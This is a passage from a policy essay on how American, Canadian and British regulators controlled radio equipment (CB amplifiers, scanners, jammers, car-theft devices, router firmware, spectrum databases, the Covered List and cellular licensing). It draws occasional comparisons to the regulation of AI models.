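In March 1978 the FCC adopted much wider rules. Any amplifier on sale for frequencies below 144 megahertz now needed the FCC's approval, and a model that worked anywhere between 24 and 35 megahertz could not get it. Two other conditions made an approved amplifier nearly useless with a CB set. It had to require at least 50 watts of input, more than twelve times the set's legal output of 4 watts. It also could not raise power by more than 15 decibels, a factor of about 32, so a 4-watt signal would come out at no more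 than about 126 watts. Commissioner Margita White dissented in part. She thought the approval requirement was enough, and pointed out that using an amplifier with a CB set was already illegal.

Because of these rules, amateurs could no longer buy a new factory-made amplifier for the 28 megahertz band, although ARRL says they had caused few of the television complaints. They could still build an amplifier for their own use or alter one they had bought, because the ban applied only to manufacturers and sellers. When the FCC proposed the rules, its chairman, Richard Wiley, worried that it might "appear to be penalizing the amateur community".

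ARRL challenged the FCC's rules in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that the commission had not properly weighed the effect on amateurs. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC*, decided in February 1980, the judges upheld the rules because they saw insufficient grounds to find that the FCC had acted unreasonably. They added that they might have been "more hesitant" than the FCC to burden amateurs who had done nothing wrong if the choice had been theirs.

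Sellers were still openly offering illegal amplifiers more than thirty years after the first ban. In November 2010 an FCC agent visited a CB shop in Lincoln, Illinois, and asked the clerk about amplifiers, which led to a citation for illegal marketing (ARRL, *FCC Issues Citation to Illinois Company for Illegal Marketing*). Agents from the Dallas office found a used amplifier with no FCC approval number on sale at a Texas truck stop (ARRL, *Another CB Retailer Comes Under FCC Scrutiny*). An Omaha company was selling amplifiers online with outputs of up to 8,200 watts, about 2,000 times what a CB set may transmit (ARRL, *FCC Targets Online Retailer in Citation*, 2013). Nobody has counted how many amplifiers are in use, so these cases cannot show what share of the trade survived. They do show the advantage of regulating sellers, since an agent could find a violation by walking into a shop.

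The FCC still had to deal with people who already owned amplifiers. To make its cases easier to prove, it presumed that a CB operator had used an amplifier if he kept one on the premises and there was other evidence of excessive power. Penalties varied widely. ARRL's *FCC Ups the Ante in Proposing Huge Fine on CB Operator* reports that the FCC proposed adding $5,000 to the normal fine for a man who had used an amplifier to disrupt other CB users after two written warnings. Another operator had interfered with a frequency used for the safety of life, and ARRL's *FCC Fines CBer for Operating Illegal Transmitter with Linear* reports that the FCC cut his fine to $500 after looking at his finances.

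Interference from CB fell sharply between 1978 and 2006. ARRL attributes this to CB users moving to mobile phones and other radio services, and to viewers moving to cable and satellite television. ARRL wanted the FCC to drop a rule and so had a reason to play down the effect of the ban, but its explanation is plausible. Applications for CB licences had collapsed by 1982, and a cable picks up a neighbour's transmitter much less easily than a rooftop aerial does. The ban probably helped a little. Cable companies protected television reception better than any filter campaign, though their aim was to sell more channels.

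Lawful users regained some of their equipment in 2006, after 28 years, when the FCC dropped the 50-watt condition and let manufacturers sell amplifiers for the amateur bands on either side of CB. It still received complaints about overpowered CB sets, so it kept a ban on amplification between 26 and 28 megahertz and on models that owners could easily alter to work there. The ban kept its purpose, but its range shrank from 11 megahertz to 2. The FCC did not mention the 15-decibel limit, which remained. That limit allows about 32-fold amplification, so an amplifier needs about 47 watts of input to reach the 1,500-watt maximum for amateurs. Some newer amateur transmitters produce less, so their owners need a second amplifier to reach full power. ARRL's *FCC Denies Expert Linears Request for Waiver of 15 dB Rule* describes a manufacturer's failed request for an exemption. Opponents objected partly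 that amateurs would exceed their own power limit.

### Scanners and cellular calls

A scanner is a receiver that steps through many frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists use scanners to follow aircraft, fire crews and the police. The first cellular phone networks sent speech as an ordinary analogue signal, so anyone nearby with a suitable scanner could hear one side of a call, and often both. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to intercept these calls. But unlike CB users, people who only listen transmit nothing, so officials had no signal to trace.

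In the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992, Congress directed the FCC to refuse approval for any scanner that could receive the cellular frequencies, that its user could readily alter to do so, or that could be equipped with a decoder for digital calls. Making such scanners in the United States or importing them became illegal in April 1994, a year after the FCC's rules took effect, but owners could keep the ones they had. Hobbyists lost little that they were entitled to, because they already could not lawfully listen to the frequencies removed from new scanners.

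On 21 December 1996 John and Alice Martin, a Florida couple, picked up a conference call between Republican leaders in the House of Representatives on a scanner in their car while driving. The Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was discussing how his party should respond to an ethics case against him, and John Boehner was on the call from a cellular phone in Florida. The Martins recorded the call and gave the tape to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House ethics committee. *The New York Times* published an account in January 1997.

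The Martins pleaded guilty and paid fines of $500 each. Boehner sued McDermott for passing on the tape, and after years of litigation the courts ordered McDermott to pay $60,000 in damages and more than $1 million in legal fees. These rules on conduct eventually worked, but only because the interception became known when the Martins came forward and the newspapers printed the call.

The FCC tightened the scanner rules in 1999, requiring manufacturers to suppress cellular signals more thoroughly and to make the tuning circuits harder to reach. By then phone companies were replacing their analogue networks with digital ones, mainly to fit more calls into the same frequencies. A digital call sounds like noise on an ordinary scanner, and encryption stops most people from turning the noise back into speech. The FCC let the companies shut down their analogue service in 2008. Researchers have since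 broken the encryption on an older generation of digital networks, so a determined eavesdropper with special equipment could still listen to some calls, but the casual listening that Congress had worried about was over. The device ban, which is still in the U.S. Code, never covered scanners built before 1994, but the digital networks protected callers from those too.

### Jammers

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other people's signals on purpose. American law prohibits selling, marketing, importing or using one. Canada also prohibits possession. Its law covers any device that can obstruct radio communication. Taken literally, that describes every transmitter, so the definition excludes equipment that meets government standards or has an authorisation.

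People who buy jammers often want to block one nearby signal and don't consider what else they might block. In August 2012, engineers at Newark airport were testing a satellite navigation system to guide landing aircraft when an FCC agent traced interference there to a pickup truck. The driver had a GPS jammer to stop his employer from tracking the truck. He gave up the device, and the FCC proposed to fine him $31,875. A rule about purpose would have fit this case poorly, because he did not intend to interfere with the airport. GPS signals are also extremely weak when they reach the ground, so it is hard to protect a receiver from even a small jammer next to it.

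The FCC's largest jammer case was against a seller, the Chinese manufacturer C.T.S. Technology, which sold jammers on its own websites and through other online shops. FCC staff ordered ten, gave American billing addresses and took delivery in the United States, according to CommLawBlog's *FCC to Chinese Jammer Company* (2014). The models ranged from pocket devices that worked over a few yards to ones that could disrupt several city blocks, and the company falsely claimed that the FCC had approved some of them. The FCC (2016) fined it $34,912,500 for marketing 285 models, which comes to $122,500 a model.

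The company never answered the charges. Wireless Estimator's *Company offering cell, drone and other jammers is fined $35 million* reported that C.T.S. had ignored repeated attempts to collect the fine, and expected the FCC to have more success collecting from a Florida man it had fined $48,000 for using a jammer. The FCC did note that C.T.S. appeared to have brought its marketing into line with American law, but other overseas sellers could take its place. A government would have the same trouble controlling an AI model through a developer abroad, such as Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. The model would also be harder to stop at the border, because customs officers can open a parcel, whereas anyone can download its weights.

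The main change since 2025 has been to let more officials use jammers. Prisoners use smuggled phones to run crimes from their cells, and American rules allowed jamming only in federal prisons. State prisons could instead use a system to detect unauthorised phones and ask the phone company to disable them. Prison Phone Justice's *FCC Issues Proposed Rule Permitting Cellphone Jammers* notes that the FCC had authorised such requests at only 34 sites since 2021.

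On 30 September 2025, the FCC proposed a way round the jammer ban in *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025). Federal law prohibits interference with authorised transmissions. The FCC reasoned that a phone smuggled into a prison is not authorised to transmit, so a prison may block it with an FCC-approved device. AT&T, Verizon and the industry association CTIA replied that the commission had no legal power to do this, according to *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr* (Office of Rep. David Kustoff, 2026). The carriers also feared that a jammer would block emergency calls from people nearby. The commissioners approved the plan unanimously on 19 November 2026, according to *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (Neenan, 2026).

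Canada has approached the same problem by exempting named users from its ban on jammers. The federal police got an exemption in 2015 and the armed forces in 2024. In March 2025 the industry minister added the federal prison service and Quebec's prisons in a five-year pilot. Canada Gazette's *Radiocommunication Act Exemption Order (Jammers — Certain Correctional Services)* (2025) gives the reasons. Incidents in which federal prison staff seized phones rose from 305 in 2019–20 to 846 in 2022–23. Incidents with drones, which can carry contraband over a wall, rose from 266 to 619 in two years. Quebec's prisons recovered 1,975 phones in the year to March 2024.

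A prison must tell the air navigation authority at least 28 days before it first switches on a jammer. Staff must limit the signal to the smallest area, fewest frequencies and shortest time needed. They need special training, and must lock the jammer away when they are not using it. If a jammer runs continuously, the prison must test whether it affects phones outside the visitor checkpoint. The government will use the results to help decide whether to let other prisons do the same.

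Companies outside the exemptions have lost a lawful use of jammers that hardly existed when Parliament wrote the ban, which is testing how military drones behave when an enemy jams them. Reevely (2026), in *Canada’s radio-jammer ban is forcing military drone makers to test in Texas*, found that drone makers could hardly do this testing in Canada. Sentinel R&D, an Ontario company, had run its trials in Texas a few weeks earlier. Its head, Kath Intson, said Canada would produce nothing effective in combat until companies could test against jamming. The armed forces are considering test sites under their own exemption. Since April 2026, the regulatory plan of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department that also manages the country's radio spectrum, has included a proposed exemption that would let suppliers research, test and make jammers under close control.

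### The Flipper Zero and car theft

Most modern cars unlock, and many start, when they receive a radio signal from the owner's key. Thieves have devices that copy or relay that signal. On 8 February 2024, at a national meeting on car theft, the Canadian government said that ISED would "pursue all avenues to ban devices used to steal vehicles" in this way, "such as the Flipper Zero", according to the news site Security Affairs. The Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized gadget for hobbyists and security testers, can read and send many of the short-range signals that remote controls and access cards use.

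Its maker, Flipper Devices, challenged the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to show evidence that thieves were using it. An expert interviewed for The Logic's *Feds plan to ban consumer hacking devices to fight car theft* said that the gangs who ship stolen cars to the Middle East were not using it. Champagne's spokesperson then narrowed the plan, writing that the government meant to restrict such devices "to legitimate actors only". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called the device impractical for stealing cars compared with more specialised tools. It also objected to the narrower plan because independent researchers who look for security flaws might not count as legitimate.

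In June 2024, Parliament gave the minister the power he wanted. He can now prohibit people by order from making, importing, selling or possessing a named kind of device, and can exempt particular groups. According to Justice Canada's *Radiocommunication Act*, intercepting radio signals without permission was already illegal, but this rule had not been effective in preventing crime. An official told a Senate committee that penalties could reach $10 million (ISED, 2024).

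The department then had to say which devices it meant. ISED's *Consultation Relating to the Use of Radiocommunication Devices in Auto Theft* (2024) listed seven types and found that many had legitimate uses. Garages and dealers use some to program replacement keys, and security companies use others to test locks and buildings. Many newer cars have a built-in transmitter that learns the signal of the owner's garage door, and ISED conceded that this can work as a "code grabber". Any restriction would therefore have to separate legitimate sales from illegitimate ones.

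The amplifier rules did not raise this difficulty, since an engineer can test whether an amplifier works between 26 and 28 megahertz, and hardly anyone except a CB user needs one that does. No such test distinguishes a thief's device from a garage-door opener, which both copy a signal and send it again. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to naming dangerous abilities in AI law because researchers do not agree on how to measure them. ISED's problem was similar but worse, because the ability it could measure was the same in both devices.

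ISED has apparently not issued an order. Its consultation closed in August 2024, and in May 2025 it was still "evaluating potential approaches", according to an update to Public Safety Canada's *National Action Plan on Combatting Auto Theft* (2024). In 2026, ISED's regulatory plan listed new exemptions for jammers but nothing on car-theft devices. Champagne had written to online retailers on the day of the national meeting, encouraging them to restrict sales, and ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) shows that ISED was still relying on voluntary action in September 2024. The number of retailers that agreed is not known.

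Canada's Parliament also made it a crime, from 20 July 2024, to possess or distribute an electronic device for the purpose of stealing cars. The law applies to users and suppliers who intend theft, so it doesn't stop a security tester from carrying a Flipper Zero. As with other laws that depend on intent, its weakness is that prosecutors have to prove the purpose.

Britain has tried to remove that weakness. Thieves use electronic devices in 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, according to Crimestoppers' *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned under new Bill*, and police could previously prosecute someone for handling one only if they could prove it was used in a specific crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, import, supply or possess such a device, with up to five years in prison. A suspect has to show a lawful reason for having it. The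 FCC's presumption against CB users who have an amplifier at home is similar, but the FCC also needs other evidence. Locksmiths and researchers can keep their tools under the British law, but may have to explain them to a police officer.

It is unclear whether the British offences are in force. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* (2026) reported that the devices were now illegal, but the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed the device measures among those that needed further steps. It is also too early to know whether the offences reduce theft. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicle security for British insurers, welcomed the Act but also wanted a wider effort by the industry, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026).

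Car theft in Canada has fallen by 33% since 2023, according to the insurers' anti-fraud group Équité Association, whose survey Global News covers in *Auto theft is falling, but few Canadians feel vehicles are secure* (2026). A device order cannot have caused the fall if ISED never issued one. Work by police and border officers is a more likely explanation. Border officers intercepted 2,277 stolen vehicles in 2024, and two joint police operations had recovered nearly 3,000 by May 2025. The new criminal offences may also have helped, and retailers may have quietly stopped selling some devices.

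Better locks cannot explain the fall either, because the government was slow to require them. At the Senate hearing in May 2024, Senator Kim Pate asked why it was pursuing devices when it would be "far more effective" to make manufacturers build safer cars. The ISED official replied that another part of the department was discussing this with the industry. The government did not publish a proposed new standard for immobilisers, the systems that stop an engine from starting without the right key, until 27 December 2025. Insurance Portal's *Manufacturers given two years to improve vehicle security* says the proposed standard includes a new category for electronic attack tools, so that manufacturers can test their cars against the devices thieves use.

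This approach doesn't require anyone to decide who is a legitimate owner of a Flipper Zero. It binds about as many companies as a sales ban would, or possibly fewer, and it works against devices that thieves buy abroad or build themselves. But carmakers will have two years to comply, and the standard covers only new vehicles. The cars now on sale will be on the road for many years, and in the Équité survey, 18% of Canadians thought those cars could withstand electronic theft.

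## Radios and routers controlled by software

ISED could not tell a thief's device from a garage-door opener by testing what each one did. Software makes such tests even less reliable. In many modern radios, code sets the frequency and power, so a device that met the rules in the laboratory can break them after its maker or owner changes the code. Engineers call these radios software-defined, and Wi-Fi routers are a familiar example.

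### How Wi-Fi came to need no licence

In May 1985 the FCC opened three bands to unlicensed communication devices. Microwave ovens and industrial equipment already filled these bands with noise. A device could transmit at up to 1 watt if it spread its signal over a wide range of frequencies, which made it less likely to disturb anyone else. Anybody could buy an approved model and use it for any lawful purpose. In return, an unlicensed device may not cause harmful interference to an authorised service and must accept any interference it receives.

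Wi-Fi grew partly out of an effort to connect cash registers to computers. According to Marcus Spectrum, a blog on spectrum policy, NCR wanted to link the computerised tills in department stores to each store's main computer. Cables were impractical because the floors were cement and shops often moved their counters. In 1987 NCR began looking for a wireless method, and staff at its Utrecht laboratory noticed the FCC's decision. Vic Hayes, who worked on the project, became the first chairman of the committee that wrote the Wi-Fi standard.

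The FCC had tried to judge what people used CB radio for, but it did not have to do that with these devices. *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation*, by FCC economist Galbi (2002), correctly predicted that radio would become a standard part of computers. ICLE notes that no auction price captures the value of unlicensed use, because the benefits are spread over billions of devices.

### Sharing a band with airport radar

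Wi-Fi later spread to frequencies around 5 gigahertz, or 5 billion cycles a second, where military and weather radars were already operating. The FCC let unlicensed devices use parts of that range on condition that they detect and avoid the radars, which is a capability-level control. A device must listen to a channel for 60 seconds and hear no radar before it transmits, and it must keep listening while it operates. If it detects radar, it must leave the channel for at least 30 minutes.

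Government and industry engineers spent three years testing prototypes. The FCC finished the rules in March 2006 and approved the first device that August. By early 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was finding interference on the radars that warn pilots of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Wind shear had contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, in which more than 600 people died.

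At San Juan in Puerto Rico, blank wedges appeared on the radar display in ten directions. NTIA engineers spent two weeks there in March 2009 and traced the interference in nine of those directions to unlicensed devices on towers and tall buildings, many of which belonged to local internet providers (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues 2010, *Case Study*). The devices should have detected the radar easily, because its signal at those sites was at least 10,000 times stronger than the weakest signal they were required to detect.

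Units of one model behaved differently indoors and outdoors. In an office, one unit detected the FCC's standard test signal every time. On a rooftop, another detected nothing during its 60-second check and began transmitting on the radar's frequency. It detected the radar after three minutes in one trial and five in the next. With its aerial facing away from the radar, it still had not detected the signal after fifteen minutes. A likely reason for the difference is that the test signal was a poor copy of the real radar's, with pulses about twice as far apart. A model from another manufacturer had no FCC identification number on its case and let users switch radar detection off. It missed the radar even with detection on.

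The engineers then moved to a laboratory in Colorado. In the second part of the study, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011) report that four devices worked as intended out of the box. Another detected the FCC's test signal but not imitations of the radar's signal until its manufacturer supplied new firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. One more had passed the FCC's tests when it was new to the market but now failed them. An update fixed it, and the engineers took this as evidence that an update can also make a compliant device non-compliant.

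According to the study's third part, by Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2012), only a minority of devices caused interference, but the FAA found similar interference at other American radars. NTIA therefore designed new test signals that copied the radar's pulses more closely and varied partly at random, in case the FAA later changed its radars. The earlier tests had the weakness that Stoica sees in pre-release tests of AI models, even though the devices had only one simple duty. The engineers could fix the tests because the radar used only 24 pulse patterns, but nobody could write a comparable list of inputs for a general-purpose model.

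The FCC put pressure on manufacturers as well as operators. Case, an engineer at Cisco, recalled reports in April 2009 that the commission was holding up approvals of new devices for the affected bands. In December 2010 its agents traced a signal at 5,605 megahertz to an AT&T transmitter on the roof of an apartment building. The San Juan radar used 5,610 megahertz, and the FCC had approved that transmitter model only for 5,735 to 5,840 megahertz. The FCC sent AT&T a notice of apparent liability (quoted by Marcus Spectrum), which is the first step towards a fine.

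Enforcement did not end the interference. In August 2019, according to Fraser (2019), the FCC issued an advisory about several companies' interference with the same San Juan radar, again from outdoor equipment run by internet providers. Providers could retune their equipment by hand, as the engineers had asked some to do in 2009, but the engineers called this a temporary fix that defeated the purpose of automatic detection.

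### The dispute over router firmware

Countries allow Wi-Fi on different frequencies and at different power levels. According to CommLawBlog (2016), manufacturers build one model that can follow many countries' rules and set it for the place of sale, so they don't have to make a separate model for each country. The setting was once a physical switch and is now usually software. The FCC accepted this if devices sold in the United States came with American settings and users could not readily change them. Some of the devices in San Juan failed the second condition because users could choose the region. Some regions had no radar rule, and the engineers did not know how many people had chosen the wrong region.

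The FCC responded by requiring manufacturers of 5-gigahertz devices to "take steps to prevent unauthorized software changes" that would make the radio break its limits. In March 2015 it published guidance on how to show compliance when applying for approval. prpl Foundation (2015) quoted a passage in which the FCC asked manufacturers how they protected a device from the installation of outside firmware "such as DD-WRT", a free replacement for the software that comes with a router.

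People installed programs such as DD-WRT to extend their home network or to build shared neighbourhood ones, and hardly any of them wanted to jam an airport radar. EFF also argued that these programs made routers safer, because manufacturers often neglect a router's firmware once it leaves the factory, while many open-source projects release regular updates. Some developers added that closed code does not guarantee compliance, since Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software that outsiders could not inspect. But it is cheaper for a manufacturer to block all outside software than to work out which changes affect the radio.

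That year the FCC also proposed to extend the security requirement to other kinds of radio equipment, and thousands of people commented. Julius Knapp, who ran its engineering office, replied on 12 November 2015 in a post that Ronan (2015) copied to a mailing list. Knapp said the FCC did not want to stop all changes to router software, and his office clarified the guidance that had named DD-WRT. An earlier FCC post, which the Benton Institute's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology* reproduces, had similarly said that manufacturers had to prevent harmful interference but could choose how.

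The clarification came too late for owners of routers from TP-Link, a large manufacturer founded in China, which had already begun to lock out other firmware. Separately, several TP-Link models had a setting that let users transmit above the approved power on certain channels. The company settled with the FCC at the start of August 2016 and agreed to pay $200,000 and run a compliance programme, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. TP-Link (2016) said its routers had met the limits when it shipped them and that it had published corrected firmware in late 2015.

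TP-Link also agreed to work with outside developers and chip makers so that customers could install third-party firmware. This was unusual because no FCC rule required routers to accept it. CommLawBlog's lawyers could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had imposed a term based only on a general policy, here that of encouraging innovation. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) pointed out that the breach was at 2.4 gigahertz, a frequency the new software rule did not cover, although CommLawBlog placed the breach at 5 gigahertz.

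The settlement bound only TP-Link, though its competitors Linksys and Asus had already said they would keep their routers open without an order. EFF welcomed the settlement but noted that a manufacturer could still lock part of a router's software. Routers usually have one layer of software that manages the network and another, closer to the hardware, that controls the radio. If the manufacturer opens only the network layer, the owner doesn't fully control the device. TP-Link confirmed that outside developers would have to show that their designs gave no access to the radio's frequency or power settings.

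Still, this compromise kept most of what users wanted and most of what the FAA needed. It depended on engineers' ability to separate the radio controls from everything else. A developer who publishes an AI model's weights has no such layer to lock, because the same weights contain both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its training to refuse dangerous requests.

### Asking a database before transmitting

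The San Juan devices failed partly because each had to recognise a radar by itself. Newer rules give that task to a central system. Each device reports its location and may transmit only with the system's authorisation.

The FCC adopted the first large version in 2015, for frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz that Navy radars use. The service is called Citizens Broadband Radio Service but is unrelated to CB radio. Federal users have first priority, followed by companies that bought priority licences at auction, and everybody else may use what is left without an individual licence. A base station registers with one of several private companies that the FCC has approved to run the system, giving its location, the height of its aerial and its approval number. It then requests a channel at a certain power. The system adds up the signals that protected users would receive and grants or refuses the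 request. The base station must keep checking in, and must stop transmitting if the system withdraws permission. When sensors along the coast detect naval radar, the system clears the channel nearby.

Rules from 2020 work similarly at 6 gigahertz, where electric utilities, railways, phone companies and emergency services run fixed microwave links. To use "standard power", which is strong enough for outdoor coverage, a Wi-Fi access point must determine its position and send it to an approved system. The system looks up licensed links in the FCC's records, works out which ones the access point could disturb, and returns a list of permitted frequencies with a maximum power for each. The access point must repeat this check at least once a day. The system needs no sensors because the links do not move. Low-power indoor routers are exempt from the check.

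*From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, 2026) used simulations to measure how protecting existing users limits newcomers' access. Where newcomers' frequencies heavily overlapped those of existing users, a program that suspended the largest contributors to any excess interference protected existing users completely but gave newcomers access only 89% of the time. A looser program raised access to 99.5% and still protected existing users in 99.9% of cases. When the simulation placed a powerful transmitter on the same frequencies within about two kilometres of a protected user, protection fell to 90%. The simulations used a simple model of how signals travel and illustrative limits, so these figures show the trade-off but don't estimate how often real services would suffer interference.

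Auction prices give a rough idea of the cost of sharing. The 2020 auction of priority licences at 3.5 gigahertz raised about $4.6 billion for 70 megahertz, or $65 million per megahertz. The next year, companies bid more than $81 billion for 280 megahertz just above that band, or about $290 million per megahertz. Buyers in the second auction got exclusive use and could transmit at much higher power, so sharing explains only part of the gap. Sharing also had benefits, since the Navy kept its radars where they were and small businesses got access they could not have bought at auction.

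A database depends on accurate information. In 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents American stations, complained that an earlier system for devices in unused television channels contained many false locations. The 6-gigahertz rules address this by requiring devices to find their own position rather than relying on installers to enter it. That helps only if the device's software is intact, so firmware still needs to be secured even with a database.

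### Handheld radios at the border

The Baofeng UV-5R, a Chinese two-way radio that costs about $30, tested whether the FCC could enforce equipment authorisation on imports. The FCC had approved a version for business users on particular frequencies. In August 2018 it cited an American importer, Amcrest, because the radios on sale could also transmit on other frequencies. The next month it warned importers, shops and users that such radios were illegal to sell if they could transmit outside their approved frequencies.

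A radio that works only on amateur frequencies needs no such approval, which gave sellers an incentive to describe a radio as amateur equipment, whatever else it could do. Approval is also based on a sample that a manufacturer sends to a laboratory, and customs officers do not test the radio in each parcel. Handheld radios with wide frequency ranges stayed on sale online for years afterwards. Unlike the makers of CB amplifiers, their sellers could reach customers from abroad through large shopping websites.

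### Barring equipment by where it was made

The FCC's Covered List uses equipment authorisation for a different purpose, national security. The commission cannot add to the list on its own initiative, but must add whatever national security agencies decide poses an unacceptable risk. The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added drones and their critical components from any foreign country, and on 23 March 2026 it added consumer routers. Morrison Foerster reports that power inverters, which turn current from solar panels into mains electricity, and advanced mobile robots followed in July.

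The agencies gave two reasons for the router ban (FCC, 2026). Dependence on foreign factories could disrupt the economy and defence, and attackers had used weaknesses in foreign-made routers to reach American homes and infrastructure. The ban applies regardless of the manufacturer's nationality, so a router that an American company designs at home and assembles abroad counts as foreign. To avoid the ban, a product must generally be made in the United States, with domestic components above 65% of the cost. Hively (2026) found in July 2026 that no consumer router was wholly American-made.

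In practice, the ban stops approval of new models only, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Shops may still sell models that were already approved, and people may keep the routers they have. A manufacturer can also ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, but it must disclose its ownership and supply chain. Asus followed Netgear in getting one in September 2026, and it lasts until March 2028, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*. TP-Link had not received one by then. Zyxel and EnGenius also received conditional approvals, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*. The rule has become a licensing system in which the security agencies choose which companies may bring out new products.

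The FCC has had to correct the Covered List repeatedly. Within two weeks of the drone decision, it exempted drones that the Department of War had already cleared, and it later removed toy drones. In August the department rewrote the definition of a power inverter. Internet providers needed a one-year waiver to modify foreign routers that were exempt from the ban, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

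Speed is one reason for these errors. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the list "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026) compared the router ban with the FCC's handling of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022, and complained that the commission had abandoned the deliberation that made its expertise useful. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimated that the year's additions would cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopted further proposals. CCIA has an interest in a high figure, but companies that must redesign products or move factories will clearly pay something.

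Others think the list is too weak. FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a submission from a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued that listed companies stayed in the American market because thousands of their devices already had approval. Enforcement of the newer rules has started modestly. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reported proposed fines against eight companies for not answering letters about whether they had tried to sell restricted devices.

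A router's country of origin is probably a poor measure of the danger it poses. One of the attacks the agencies cited was Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese state hackers hid their traffic behind routers in American homes and offices. The US Justice Department said in January 2024 that most of those routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Both companies are American. A ban on new foreign models does nothing about old routers already in use, and may encourage people to keep them longer. Requiring every manufacturer to supply updates for a fixed number of years would address the lack of updates directly. But it would not address the agencies' other worry, that a foreign government could order a factory to build in a back door or cut off supply. A laboratory test of a finished router is also unlikely to find a well-hidden back door.

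## Licences that let the holder change the use

Wi-Fi makers could try out new products because the FCC had opened whole bands to any approved device. Companies with licences had much less freedom, because until the 1990s an American licence normally fixed the service and often the technology too. A television station, for example, could not use its frequencies for cellular telephones even if nobody else's reception would suffer, as a Cato Institute paper points out. Anyone with a new use for the spectrum had to persuade the FCC to take frequencies from an existing use.

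### The wait for cellular telephones

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, started a mobile telephone service in 1946. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, so each conversation occupied a channel for up to 50 miles around. In 1976 AT&T's system in New York could still serve only 545 subscribers, and new customers could wait for years.

Cellular telephony divides a city into small areas, called cells, each with a low-powered transmitter, so two callers a few miles apart can use the same channel. Switching equipment passes a call from one cell to the next as the caller moves. An operator that runs short of capacity can split its cells into smaller ones. According to Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, the design promised a thousandfold increase in service.

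In Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, former FCC chief economist Thomas Hazlett estimates that cellphones were delayed by nearly four decades. AT&T wanted to start developing a cellular system in 1947, but the FCC preferred services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury". In 1949 it gave 59.2% of the relevant frequencies to television and 4.7% to land mobile radio, which included car telephones. The television channels provided about 17,000 slots for stations across the country, but only 603 stations were on the air in 1962. Many of the empty slots kept stations from interfering with each other, but broadcasters also defended channels that nobody was using.

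Hazlett's starting date is too early. Cellular systems relied on microprocessors and computer-controlled switches, and AT&T did not send the FCC a technical description of one until December 1971. The delay after that is harder to excuse. In 1970 the FCC had decided to move some television channels to mobile radio, and it then spent twelve years changing its mind about who should get them:

| Date | FCC's plan for cellular service | Frequencies |
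|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | Cellular service approved in principle | 64 MHz |
| 1974 | One system per city, run by a telephone company | 40 MHz |
| March 1975 | One system per city, run by any qualified carrier | 40 MHz |
| March 1982 | Two competing systems per city, one of them for the telephone company | 20 MHz each |

Broadcasters did not want to lose the channels. The small companies that competed with AT&T in mobile telephones feared it would put them out of business, and they took the FCC to court. Motorola, which sold radios to those companies and to the many firms with private radio networks, quarrelled with AT&T over the design. AT&T applied to run a trial in Chicago in July 1975, but the FCC did not agree until March 1977. Commercial service began there on 13 October 1983, nearly four years after it began in Tokyo.

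This episode supports Wheeler's complaint about licensing, since most of the opponents held FCC licences and used the commission's procedures to delay a rival service. But the rules on use explain only part of the delay. Even if television stations had been free to sell their channels to a telephone company, somebody would still have had to decide whether AT&T could buy them all, and the argument over monopoly took up much of the 1970s.

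### Estimates of the loss

Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, estimated that the delay cost consumers about $100 billion. In Hausman (1997), *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, he compared prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest markets from 1989 to 1993. He found that a 10% higher price went with only about 5% fewer subscribers, which implies that many subscribers would have paid much more than they did. He estimated that consumers' gain from the service, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, was $49.8 billion a year by 1994, or $24.2 billion on a more cautious assumption about the shape of demand.

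He then estimated what people would have gained in 1983 if the service had already been running for ten years. Assuming prices 50% above those of 1994, he got $33.5 billion for that year. When he also assumed half as many subscribers as in 1994, the figure fell to $16.7 billion. In a 1991 study that Hazlett also relies on, Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated a total loss of $85 billion from a ten-year delay.

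The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on Hausman's paper, objected that the method depends on guessing demand at prices nobody had observed. He also wanted the calculation to include substitutes and any benefits of waiting, though he found the cautious figure believable. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out that the 1974 and 1975 plans would have given each city a single operator, so an earlier start might have meant a monopoly. He added that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, and that phones would presumably have cost even more in the 1970s.

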